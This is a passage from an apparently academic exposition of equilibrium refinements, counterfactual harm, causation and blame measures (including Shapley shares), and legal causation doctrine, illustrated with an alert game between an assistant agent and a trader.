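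In the alert game, each agent makes only one decision, so both have sufficient recall and an equilibrium is certain to exist.

### The warehouse robots

Hammond and colleagues use a game between two warehouse robots to show that subgame perfection may not be enough to determine what happens. Robot one fulfils orders and chooses whether to move quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it breaks something with probability 1/3. Robot two sees how fast robot one moves, but not whether anything broke, and decides whether to patrol. If it patrols, it repairs any damage, but half the time it gets in the way and robot one fails to complete its order.

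Robot one earns 5 for a quick order or 2 for a slow one, and loses 3 for a breakage. Robot two earns 6 if everything ends up in good repair and loses 1 for patrolling. The published average payoffs are:

| Robot one | Robot two | Robot one's payoff | Robot two's payoff | Probability of a breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | patrols | 2 | 5 | 1/3 |
| quick | does not patrol | 4 | 4 | 1/3 |
| slow | patrols | 1 | 5 | 0 |
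| slow | does not patrol | 2 | 6 | 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols whatever robot one does. Patrolling after a slow move is an empty threat, since robot two would get 5 instead of 6. Subgame perfection removes this threat by requiring robot two to patrol exactly when robot one moves quickly. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so subgame perfection does not determine whether it moves quickly, with a 1/3 chance of a breakage, or slowly, with none.

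*Trembling hand perfect equilibrium*, also due to Selten, allows for mistakes. We require every agent to take every action with at least some small probability, find a Nash equilibrium of this modified game, and then let the small probabilities shrink to zero. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling hand perfect if it is the limit of such Nash equilibria for at least one choice of the small probabilities.

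Suppose robot two follows its subgame perfect rule but makes occasional mistakes. With probability ε it fails to patrol after a quick move, and with probability ε′ it patrols after a slow one. Robot one's average payoffs are

- quick: (1 − ε) × 2 + ε × 4 = 2 + 2ε
- slow: (1 − ε′) × 2 + ε′ × 1 = 2 − ε′.

Robot two's mistakes help robot one if it moves quickly and hurt it if it moves slowly, so robot one moves quickly however small ε and ε′ are. This leaves only the prediction with a 1/3 chance of a breakage.

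This result depends on an exact tie, so a half-point change in one payoff matters as much as the choice of refinement. To get the published payoff of 2 for a quick move with a patrol, we have to assume that robot one also escapes the breakage penalty when robot two obstructs the order: ½ × (5 − 1) = 2. If the penalty applied whether or not the order was completed, the payoff would be 1.5. Robot one would then move slowly in every subgame perfect equilibrium, and small mistakes would not change that. If a repair cancelled the penalty, the payoff would be 2.5, and robot one would always move quickly.

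Trembles also rule out the peaceful outcome in another example from Hammond and colleagues. Two governments' security agencies use algorithms to decide whether to launch a cyber-attack on each other. Neither attacking is one Nash equilibrium, and both attacking is another. If there is any chance the other side will attack by mistake, attacking is the better choice, so only mutual attack is trembling-hand perfect.

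### Why silence survives both tests

Neither test removes the silent equilibria of the costly alert game.

Requiring subgame perfection doesn't rule out any Nash equilibria here, because we can't separate the two decisions. The assistant's best rule depends on how the trader would react, and the trader's best rule depends on when the assistant sends alerts, so any subgame that contains one decision must also contain the other, along with the news and both payoffs. Such a subgame can leave out only H, the third party's loss, and leaving H out doesn't change the equilibria.

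Both equilibria are trembling hand perfect. For the silent equilibrium, suppose the assistant intends to stay silent but sends an alert by mistake with probability ε, whether the news is true or false. After an alert, the news is still true with probability 1/4, so the trader holds, and the assistant is right to stay silent. As ε approaches zero, this behaviour approaches the silent equilibrium, in which the trader always holds. In the alert equilibrium, every choice is strictly better than the alternative, so small mistakes don't change which choice is best.

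The silent equilibrium does not need the mistakes to be exactly equal. If the assistant sends accidental alerts with probability ε₁ when the news is true and ε₂ when it is false, the trader's belief after an alert is

Pr(true | alert) = ε₁ / (ε₁ + 3ε₂).

The trader is willing to hold as long as this is at most 1/2, that is, when ε₁ is at most three times ε₂. A program with a random fault could easily meet this condition. A person who takes more care to avoid larger losses might not. If the trader always holds, the assistant loses 1 by sending a true alert and 4 by sending a false one, so such a person might well send true alerts by mistake much more often than false ones, and the trader would then be right to sell.

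Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the usual solution for signalling games, has the same gap. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes these games as having a sender with private information and a receiver who sees only the sender's message. Its definition of the equilibrium includes the receiver's beliefs as well as both agents' strategies. The receiver can use Bayes' rule to interpret a message only if some type of sender sends it in equilibrium. The trader can therefore believe that an unexpected alert is probably false, and the silent equilibrium survives.

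### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps proposed a test for exactly these beliefs in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Their *intuitive criterion* asks who could possibly gain by sending an unexpected message. We apply it to an equilibrium in three steps:

1. Take a message that nobody sends in the equilibrium. For each type of sender, compare the equilibrium payoff with the best payoff that the message could bring, allowing any response that would be sensible for the receiver under some belief.
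2. If a type would do worse even with the best response, assume that the message did not come from that type.
3. Work out how the receiver would respond if it believed this. If some remaining type would now be sure to gain by sending the message, reject the equilibrium.

In a silent equilibrium, the assistant gets 0 whether the news is true or false. If it sends an alert, its best outcome is that the trader sells, which would give it 2 if the news is true and −1 if the news is false. An assistant with false news could not gain from an alert, so a trader who receives one should conclude that the news is true and sell. An assistant with true news would then gain 2 by sending an alert, so every silent equilibrium fails the test.

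The alert equilibrium satisfies the intuitive criterion because both messages occur in it, so the trader can interpret each by Bayes' rule. If we accept the criterion, the only prediction for the costly game is therefore that the third party loses with probability 1/4.

With equal trembles, the trader interprets an unexpected alert as a slip that could have happened in either case. Under the intuitive criterion, the trader interprets it as a deliberate choice by someone who expected to gain from it. Which interpretation is more reasonable depends on the sender. The trader has good reason to treat an alert as noise if they know the alert system is faulty, but not if the alert comes from a careful colleague.

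The criterion compares the alert with the old payoff from silence, which is 0. This comparison remains correct here even if the trader starts to interpret alerts as true news. The trader should then also interpret silence as a sign of false news, but it already holds after silence and would have even more reason to do so. In some other games, the new interpretation of silence could change the payoff from silence and make the comparison wrong.

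The criterion also requires the trader to know what the assistant stands to gain. Suppose the trader wrongly thinks the assistant earns nothing from sales. The trader would then believe that any alert, true or false, loses the assistant money. Step 2 would exclude both types, and the trader would have no basis for deciding what the alert meant.

Even with full knowledge, the result depends on the cost of 1 per alert. In the basic version, which has no such cost, a false alert followed by a sale gives the assistant exactly 0, the same as silence, so we can't exclude false news in step 2. The equilibrium in which the assistant stays silent and the trader always holds therefore survives. Adding a small cost per alert makes alerts more credible, and under this criterion the prediction must then include the harm.

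### Reporting harm when several equilibria remain

If more than one equilibrium survives, we need a rule for turning them into a statement about harm. In the framework of Hammond and colleagues, a question about a game has a set of answers, one for each equilibrium, and we can ask whether something holds in all of them. For the costly alert game, with w as the probability that the agents play the alert equilibrium, the main options give these results:

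| Rule | Alert and silent equilibria allowed | Only the alert equilibrium allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Is harm possible in every equilibrium? | no | yes |
| Is harm possible in at least one? | yes | yes |
| Highest probability of harm | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of harm weighted by w | w/4 | 1/4 |

To show that the assistant will cause harm whichever equilibrium the agents play, we need the "every" rule. To guarantee the third party's safety, we need the highest probability of harm in any equilibrium, because nothing in the model prevents the agents from playing that equilibrium. This probability is more informative than whether harm is possible in at least one equilibrium, since even a one-in-a-million risk would count as possible. To weigh the third party's losses against the trader's gains, we need an average, which requires a value for w.

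If we give each equilibrium the same weight, the predicted harm depends on how we count plans for an event that never happens. With pure policies, there is one alert equilibrium and one silent equilibrium, so equal weights give a harm probability of 1/8. If we also allow random rules, there are infinitely many silent equilibria, and equal weights would give the alert equilibrium negligible weight.

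The UK home insurance market is a more realistic example of how much the rule matters. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, proposed to stop insurers from charging new and renewing customers different prices, and expected fewer customers to switch insurer as a result. Hammond and colleagues model two firms, one with 60% of the customers. They assume that 72% of customers are "savvy", meaning they can switch at a cost of £38, and that the rest never switch.

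Before the ban, both firms charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. The £38 difference equals the cost of switching, so savvy customers are indifferent between staying and switching. Depending on which option each firm's savvy customers choose, 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of all customers switch. After the ban, either 0% or 43.2% switch. If the possible outcomes are weighted equally, the average share who switch falls from 36% to 21.6%, which supports the regulator's expectation.

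The highest figure also falls, from 72% to 43.2%, but the lowest stays at 0%. If nobody switched before the ban and 43.2% did afterwards, switching would rise. The ban therefore reduces switching on average, but not for every pair of equilibria.

The average customer's benefit from insurance, after the price and any switching cost, falls from £52 to about £23 whichever equilibria we compare, so we don't need weights to estimate the effect on customers' welfare. In this simplified model, the firms do better by charging high prices to people who won't leave than by competing for those who might. The conclusion that the ban hurts customers depends on the model's other assumptions, but not on how people break ties.

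### How real players choose

A value for w has to come from evidence about how the players behave. Recent results give little reason to assume that language models will play a particular equilibrium.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tests language models in a bluffing game. Each player receives a private value from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and sets a threshold for challenging claims. In the equilibrium the study computes, one third of the claims at each level open to challenge are bluffs. A challenger gains 4 by catching a bluff and loses 2 by challenging an honest claim, so challenging breaks even on average: 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0. The models played differently from one another, so a prediction that works for one may fail for another.

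It is also hard to measure how far a player departs from equilibrium. An earlier version of the study compared the models with a target of 0.340, which was derived from payoffs that did not match the game the models had played. The corrected version does not claim that its equilibrium is the only one, so a model that departs from it might be reasoning badly or playing a different equilibrium.

Communication can make behaviour harder to predict. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had agents based on four language models play four games with different cooperative equilibria. The agents could exchange ordinary language, numerical signals or random sequences. Structured messages changed the final payoffs for most games and models, but without a predictable pattern. The researchers take this as evidence against assuming that such agents will settle into stable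 equilibria whatever other abilities they have.

This matters for the alert game because the alert is a message. But a change in cooperation does not show how an agent interprets a message it never expected to receive. To test the intuitive criterion on the alert game, we would need to start the agents in a silent equilibrium, let some true alerts through, and see whether the trader sells.

We could model the agents as imperfect reasoners instead of choosing among exact equilibria. A common approach makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff), with each agent taking the other's imperfect choices into account. The agents choose at random when λ is 0 and choose the better action more reliably as λ rises. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* also uses a single λ to represent bounded rationality across four kinds of behaviour.

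Applying this model to the costly alert game gives the following illustrative results:

| λ | Probability of an alert when the news is false | Probability that the trader sells after an alert | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Better reasoning does not steadily reduce the harm, because between λ = 1 and λ = 2 the trader becomes much more willing to act on alerts while the assistant still sends a fair number of false ones. At λ = 1, the total happens to match the alert equilibrium, but about two fifths of the harmful sales follow false news, compared with none in the exact equilibrium.

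The silent equilibria disappear in this model as λ becomes large. A false alert always reduces the assistant's payoff by 3 more than a true one does, so the odds of an alert are e^(3λ) times as high when the news is true, or about 20 times as high at λ = 1. Accidental alerts are then mostly true, the trader learns to sell on them, and the assistant has a reason to send more. Equal trembles preserve silence because the probability of each mistake doesn't depend on how much it reduces the payoff.

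Other kinds of imperfect reasoning could keep the agents silent. A trader who has learned to ignore all automated messages will never discover that these alerts are reliable, because the assistant has no reason to send costly messages that nobody acts on. A trader who believes every alert will sell, and in the costly version will turn out to be right. Both traders could face the same assistant with the same payoffs, so to predict whether the third party gets hurt, we would need to know what each trader was used to before the game began.

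## Measuring the harm and dividing responsibility between agents

In one play of the costly alert game, the news is true, the assistant sends an alert, the trader sells and the third party loses. To divide responsibility for this loss, we need to know what would have happened if one agent had acted differently, which depends on how the other would have responded. Unless stated otherwise, both agents follow the alert equilibrium, so the trader sells if and only if the assistant sends an alert. The third party's utility is 0 if it loses and 1 otherwise. All results for this game are invented illustrations.

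### Harm compared with a default action

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a number by comparing the actual outcome with what would have followed from a *default action*, which the modeller chooses:

h = Σ Pr(y* under ā | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}.

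Here a is the action taken, ā is the default action, y is the actual outcome, and U is the utility of the person affected. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced. Cases where the default would have been worse for the person count as benefits instead. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. The first does no harm compared with no treatment, because everyone who dies would also have died without it. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated.

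In the alert game, let the assistant's default be silence and the trader's be holding. If the assistant had stayed silent, the trader would have held, so the alert's harm is 1. If the trader had held, there would have been no loss, so the sale's harm is also 1. This measure therefore attributes the same loss in full to both acts.

The result for the assistant requires an assumption about the trader. Suppose the trader sells with probability 0.8 after an alert and 0.4 after silence. The expected harm of an alert is the probability that the trader would sell after an alert but hold after silence. The decision rule doesn't determine this probability, because it doesn't specify whether a trader who sold after an alert would also have sold after silence. The harm is at least 0.4, the amount by which the alert raises the chance of a loss, and at most 0.6, the chance that the trader holds after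 silence. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound of this kind when the structural model is unknown. A structural causal game gives an exact answer, because it specifies what the trader would do after each message for every value of the trader's background variable.

The default can also be a policy, and then we must decide whether the trader adapts to it. Suppose the news is true with probability 3/4. The alert equilibrium still exists, and in it the trader takes silence as proof that the news is false. If we replace this one alert with silence and keep the trader's rule, the trader holds, so the harm is 1. This is a *post-policy intervention*, a change made after the agents have chosen their policies. Under a *pre-policy intervention*, the trader would know in advance that the assistant never sends alerts. The trader would then learn nothing from silence and would sell, gaining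 2 on average, and the third party would lose anyway. The harm is 0 compared with that default.

Richens and colleagues also define a *path-specific* harm, which counts only the effects along chosen causal paths. They apply it to a case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The total harm Alice causes is 0, since Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. If we hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed, so that Eve steals nothing, the *direct harm* Alice causes is 1.

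The same step has the opposite effect in the alert game. If we hold the sale fixed, the third party would have suffered the loss even if the assistant had stayed silent, so the assistant's direct harm is 0 although its total harm is 1. Measuring only direct harm would attribute none of the third party's losses to the assistant, because all its influence on the third party passes through the trader.

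Richens and colleagues use different measures of harm for different cases. In one of their examples, Alice steals $1 from Bob and so stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death. The two cases have the same equations, but Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft, which gives 1, and total harm for the shooting, which gives 0. They justify using total harm on the grounds that Alice shot Bob to change what Eve would do. Choosing which causal paths to count therefore already involves a moral judgement about the case.

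### Harm as the cause of a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a free choice of paths lets the modeller tailor the result. They use a general definition of *actual causation* instead, meaning the relation between one particular event and another that it caused. They adapt the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, under which X = x rather than x′ caused an outcome φ rather than φ′ if three conditions hold:

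- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: For some set of variables W, if X had been x′ and W had kept its actual values, φ′ would have happened.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets these conditions by itself.

If W can be empty, X = x is a *but-for cause*, since the outcome would not have happened without it. Allowing a non-empty W covers cases like the golf clubs example, where we count Alice's theft as a cause by holding fixed that Eve stole nothing.

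The alert and the sale are both but-for causes of the third party's loss. The truth of the news is also a but-for cause, because the assistant would not have sent a false alert. If the sale is held fixed, the loss no longer depends on the alert, but AC2 requires only one suitable set W of variables to hold fixed, and the empty set qualifies.

Beckers and colleagues then say that an act harms a person if

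- H1: the person's actual utility is below a default utility, and
- H2: the act, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The act *strictly* harms the person if it is also true that the alternative would not in fact have left them worse off (H3). The default utility represents what the person could reasonably expect. A waiter in the United States can expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him, but in much of Europe the same customer only fails to benefit him. If the third party can expect not to suffer the loss, the alert and the sale both strictly harm it.

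Their main example depends on how a driver would have responded to an alert he never received. A self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, and its design standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to react. The car steers into the safety fence without alerting him. Bob is injured, though less badly than if the car had hit the vehicle.

If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. H2 is satisfied because, if we hold fixed that the collision did not happen, doing nothing would have left him unhurt. H3 fails because doing nothing would actually have led to the collision. Bob claims that he could have swerved around the vehicle if alerted. If we add an alert as a third option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition clarifies what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but we would need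 evidence about Bob's driving to settle it.

Richens and colleagues reply that being an actual cause of a bad outcome isn't enough for harm. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer does not attempt one, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. AC2 lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore harmed the soldier under Beckers and colleagues' definition, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. H3 does not rule out this verdict, because death after a failed rescue is no worse than death without one.

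We get the same problem if one trader sells when the assistant sends an alert and another sells when it doesn't, since one of them will sell whatever the assistant does. We can still count the alert as a cause of the loss if we hold the second trader's actual choice fixed. That is a reasonable way to explain how this loss came about, but a poor way to judge whether the assistant could have prevented it.

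Compensation by another agent causes a different difficulty. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve then gives him the same amount. If Bob's default utility is what he had before the theft, H1 fails and the theft does not count as harming him. To avoid this, we would have to raise the default by the amount stolen, which is hard to justify. Direct harm equals the full amount stolen, because it is calculated with Eve's gift held fixed. An insurer that repaid the third party in full would likewise remove all the harm under the default-based definition, but none of the direct harm.

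### Causes and strategies

Some accounts of responsibility ask whether a group of agents caused an outcome, and others whether it had a strategy to prevent it. Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, sets out this contrast. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect the two approaches by turning a structural causal model into a *causal concurrent game structure*, a tree of states and actions:

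1. Separate the variables that agents control from those that belong to the environment.
2. Order the agents by their place in the causal graph, so that each moves after the agents that influence it.
3. At each state, draw one branch for every combination of actions open to the agents who move there.
4. Treat each action as an intervention on the causal model, and use the model to calculate the remaining variables.

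They apply this to a car with a distracted driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The driver and the detector move first, then the assistant, which gives a tree of 13 states. In the case they examine, there is an obstacle, the detector signals, the assistant brakes and the car stops safely. The car would have crashed if the detector had not signalled, because the assistant would have kept going, or if the assistant had ignored the signal. The signal and the braking are therefore both but-for causes of the safe outcome, just as the alert and the sale are both but-for causes of the loss.

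Their general result is that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented it if everyone else had followed the causal model. In the alert game, the assistant could have stayed silent and the trader could have held, so each had such a strategy.

The equivalence holds only for groups with no unnecessary members, a qualification the proof omits. The assistant and the trader together also had a strategy to prevent the loss, but AC3 excludes the pair as a joint cause because either could have prevented it alone.

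The proviso about everyone else matters more for the assistant than for the trader. The trader could have guaranteed no loss by holding, whatever the assistant did. The assistant had no such guarantee, because the trader could still sell if the assistant stayed silent. If we hold agents responsible only for outcomes they could have prevented whatever the others did, the trader is responsible and the assistant isn't. If we instead predict that the trader will follow its usual rule, both are responsible.

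The method works only for deterministic models without causal loops, and each tree covers one setting of the background variables. For the alert game, we would need one tree for true news and another for false. The trees also have no payoffs, so we can't use them to determine whether the agents would want to follow the prescribed behaviour. Kerkhove and colleagues suggest adding utilities as an extension.

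### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, an act either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern introduced degrees in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). If an act is a cause, its *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the act. If the act is not a cause, its degree is 0.

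Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch before any one of the others could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who backed the winner has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second.

In the alert game, the loss depends on each agent's act without any other change, so k is 0 for both. The assistant and the trader each have a degree of responsibility of 1, for a total of 2.

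Now suppose ten traders receive the alert, all ten sell, and any one sale is enough to cause the loss. The loss would depend on any one trader only if the other nine held, so each trader's degree of responsibility is 1/10. The assistant's degree is still 1, because none of them would have sold if it had stayed silent. An agent that sends the same message to many people can have much more responsibility than any of the people who act on it.

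Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by the probability it gave each one. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

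The assistant and the trader can have different degrees of blame even though they are equally responsible. Suppose the assistant thought there was a 70% chance that the trader sold on alerts and a 30% chance that the trader always held. Its degree of blame for the alert is then 0.7. If the trader thought there was only a 10% chance that selling would hurt anyone, the trader's degree of blame is 0.1. Ignorance can lower an agent's blame under this measure, so we may prefer to use the beliefs that the agent ought to have had. For the assistant, these would depend on how well it should have been able to predict the trader.

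### What it would have cost to avoid the harm

It seems unfair to blame an agent equally for harm it could have avoided for free and harm it could have avoided only at great cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include this in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They compare the action a with an alternative a′:

blameworthiness = max{0, Pr(harm if a) − Pr(harm if a′)} × (N − max{0, c(a′) − c(a)}) / N.

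The first factor is how much the alternative would have lowered the probability of harm, according to the agent's beliefs. The second reduces the blame if the alternative costs more than the action taken, where c gives the cost of each action and N is a number larger than any cost. The larger N is, the less cost reduces the blame. An agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives.

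In the alert game, suppose the assistant is certain that the trader sells when alerted, and the trader knows that a sale harms the third party. The assistant would have given up 2 units of payoff by staying silent, and the trader would have given up 4 by holding.

| N | Assistant | Trader |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The assistant is more blameworthy for every N, because it had less to lose by preventing the harm. But the size of the gap depends heavily on N, which the game does not determine. If the assistant assigned only a 70% probability to the trader reacting, its expected gain from the alert would be 1.1 and its blameworthiness at N = 10 would fall to about 0.62.

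The formula measures one agent at a time, so it can miss harm that several agents could have prevented only together. If two traders both sell and either sale is enough to cause the loss, neither could have lowered the probability of harm by holding, so each has a blameworthiness of 0. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) addresses this by calculating the blameworthiness of groups and then dividing it among their members with the Shapley value. If we ignore costs, the two traders together have a blameworthiness of 1, and each gets half.

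### Shares from the Shapley value

The *Shapley value* comes from the theory of cooperative games and gives shares that add up to the total. To apply it to harm, we choose a baseline for each agent, switch the agents one at a time from the baseline to what they really did, and record how much harm each switch adds. An agent's share is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which we could make the switches. With two agents, the assistant's share is

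½ × [v(assistant) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(trader)],

where v gives the harm when only the named agents do what they really did and the rest follow their baselines.

We can apply this to the agents' actions or to their policies. For actions, the baseline is that the assistant sends no alert and the trader holds. For policies, the baseline is that the assistant never sends alerts and the trader always holds. The news is true throughout.

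| Who departs from the baseline | Harm when we switch actions | Harm when we switch policies |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 |
| assistant | 0 | 0 |
| trader | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The division over actions gives the assistant 0 and the trader 1. The division over policies gives each of them 1/2.

The two divisions differ only when the trader alone departs from the baseline. If we switch actions, the trader sells although no alert came, and the third party loses. This treats the sale as an act that would have happened without an alert. If we switch policies, the trader follows its real rule of selling only after an alert, so it holds. This treats the sale as a response to the alert, so the loss requires both an assistant that sends alerts and a trader that acts on them.

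The trader in the alert game would never sell without an alert, so dividing responsibility over actions relies on behaviour that the trader's policy rules out. This is a reason to prefer the division over policies when explaining the loss. Someone who thinks that a free decision makes the decider solely responsible might still prefer the division over actions, but that is a moral view, which the causal model neither supports nor refutes.

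Friedenberg and Halpern's approach gives the same result as the division over policies. If we ignore costs and let the trader respond to the assistant, either agent alone could have prevented the loss, and so could the pair. Each agent alone and the pair therefore have a value of 1, and the Shapley value again gives each agent half.

The baseline can change the sign of a share. Suppose we compare the trader with a careless one who always sells. The third party would then lose at the baseline too, so the total to divide is 0. The assistant's share is 1/2 and the trader's is −1/2. The trader gets credit for paying attention to alerts, because doing so would have prevented the loss if the assistant had stayed silent.

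Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic compared ways of dividing blame in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), for teams that make a series of decisions towards a shared goal and fall short of the best possible result. They found that the Shapley value may not give agents an incentive to improve their policies, and that the Banzhaf index may assign agents more blame than the total shortfall. They proposed a method that avoids both problems but leaves some of the shortfall unassigned.

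The Banzhaf index gives equal weight to every possible group of other agents, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order of agents. With two agents the measures are equal, so they give the same result in the alert game. Suppose instead that three traders sell and the loss occurs if at least two do. Each trader's sale makes the difference in two of the four possible combinations of the others' choices, so each has a Banzhaf index of 1/2. These indices add up to 1.5 for a single loss, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to 1.

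### Following an effect through other agents

With all these measures, we start from the harm and look for the agents who caused it. We can also start from one agent's action and work out how much of its effect passes through a chosen set of other agents. Triantafyllou, Radanovic and colleagues call this an *agent-specific effect* in a 2024 paper of that name. To calculate it, we keep the first agent's action at a reference value, but have those agents act as they would have if the first agent had acted differently.

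In the alert game, we keep the assistant silent but have the trader sell, as the trader would have done after an alert. The third party loses, so the agent-specific effect through the trader is 1. The total effect of the alert is also 1, so the whole effect passes through the trader.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2025), from the same group, splits the total effect of an action into one part that passes through later decisions and another that passes through changes in the environment. It uses the Shapley value to divide the first part among the agents who made those decisions. The researchers tested the method in a grid world with agents assisted by language models, and in a simulator of sepsis treatment where a clinician can override an AI's choice.

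The split can depend on which part we change first. Return to Koller and Milch's example of Alice, who poisons Bob's tree, and suppose that a healthy tree never dies. A poisoned tree dies with probability 0.8, or 0.3 if Bob calls the tree doctor, which he does whenever the tree looks sick. These numbers are invented. The poison's total effect is 0.3, and we can divide it in two ways:

| Order of changes | Effect through Bob | Effect through the tree |
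|---|---|---|
| Bob's response, then the poison | 0 | 0.3 |
| the poison, then Bob's response | −0.5 | 0.8 |

Bob's decision to call the doctor changes nothing if the tree is healthy and prevents much of the damage if it is poisoned. Both rows are correct, so a statement about "the effect through Bob" is incomplete unless it specifies the state of the tree.

The agent-specific effect divides the effect of the assistant's alert, so a value of 1 does not mean that the trader deserves all the blame. We could equally well use it to show that the assistant caused the loss by influencing the trader. Assigning responsibility requires a further step beyond measuring influence.

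*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) measures influence and responsibility separately in a simulation of automated cars joining a motorway. To measure one car's influence on another, it predicts what the second car will do next given the first car's actual action, and compares this with the average prediction over all the actions the first car could have taken. It bases an agent's responsibility on how much the agent's action raises the risk of especially bad outcomes compared with a safe reference policy.

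In the alert game, the same comparison gives both an alert and silence an influence score of ln 2, or about 0.69, because either message determines what the trader will do. Only the alert leads to a loss, so influence alone would not distinguish the harmful message from the harmless one. In dense traffic, Teng and colleagues' method had a success rate 66.04% higher and a crash rate 56.23% lower than the best competing method on each measure. These results cover the whole training method, which also includes a separate safety check on policy changes, so they don't show how much the responsibility measure contributed.

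### Whether the shares have to add up

Dividing a fixed total of responsibility can oddly reduce an agent's share when more people become involved. Suppose every sale also needs approval from a broker, who approves everything. The loss now requires all three policies, so with a baseline broker who refuses every sale, the Shapley value gives each agent 1/3. The assistant's share has fallen from 1/2, although it behaves as before, knows as much and could prevent the loss just as easily. A company could keep reducing its assistant's share by adding more people who approve every request. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the assistant's degree of responsibility stays at 1 however many people are added, although it may seem wrong that the assistant and the trader can each be fully responsible for one loss.

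A fixed total makes more sense when we use the shares to charge the agents for the harm. Suppose the third party's loss is worth 3, in the same units as the agents' payoffs, and the sale earns the assistant 2 and the trader 4. If we charge each agent the full 3, the assistant will stop sending alerts, and the two agents will give up 6 to prevent a loss of 3. If we charge each agent half, the assistant still gains 0.5 and the trader 2.5, so the sale goes ahead and the charges can fully compensate the third party.

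Equal shares do not always work either. If the loss were 5, the agents' combined gain of 6 would still exceed it, but the assistant would owe 2.5 for a sale that earned it only 2, so it would stay silent unless the trader paid part of its share.

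## Whether a free decision breaks the causal chain

The measures in the previous section count the alert as a cause of the third party's loss, even though the trader was free to hold. Many lawyers would disagree, because they think that when an adult knowingly chooses to do something harmful, that choice is the cause of the harm and what other people did beforehand is only background.

### Hart and Honoré's principle

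The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the standard account in *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985). Suppose one person creates a situation and a second person exploits it to do harm. On their account, the first person did not cause the harm if the second person's act was free, deliberate and informed, and the two were not working together. According to *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré thought courts take such rules from ordinary causal judgement, which separates causes from "mere conditions".

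In an example from *Causation in the Law*, a man throws a lit cigarette into a shrub, which catches fire. If the wind spreads the flames, he caused the larger fire. If somebody else deliberately pours petrol on the flames, that person caused it.

The principle has several exceptions:

- *Coercion*: the later person acts under a threat or to save a life. In *R v Pagett* (1983), a man used a girl as a shield while shooting at police officers. They fired back and killed her, and the court held that he had caused her death.
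- *Deception and mistake*: the later person does not know what they are doing, like a nurse who gives a patient poison that someone has labelled as medicine.
- *Incapacity*: the later person is a young child, or is too ill or confused to make a responsible choice.
- *A duty to guard against the later act*: in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole some jewellery. The decorator was liable for the loss because he had a duty to keep thieves out.

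The duty exception is harder to explain than the others. A coerced, deceived or confused person does not make a fully free and informed choice, so the principle does not apply to them. The thief acted freely and knew what he was doing, yet the decorator was liable.

### R v Kennedy (No 2)

*Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a case note in the *Journal of Criminal Law*, gives the facts of the leading English case. Marco Bosque told Kennedy he wanted something to make him sleep. Kennedy warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it over. Bosque injected himself, gave back the empty syringe, and soon appeared to stop breathing. He was pronounced dead at the hospital.

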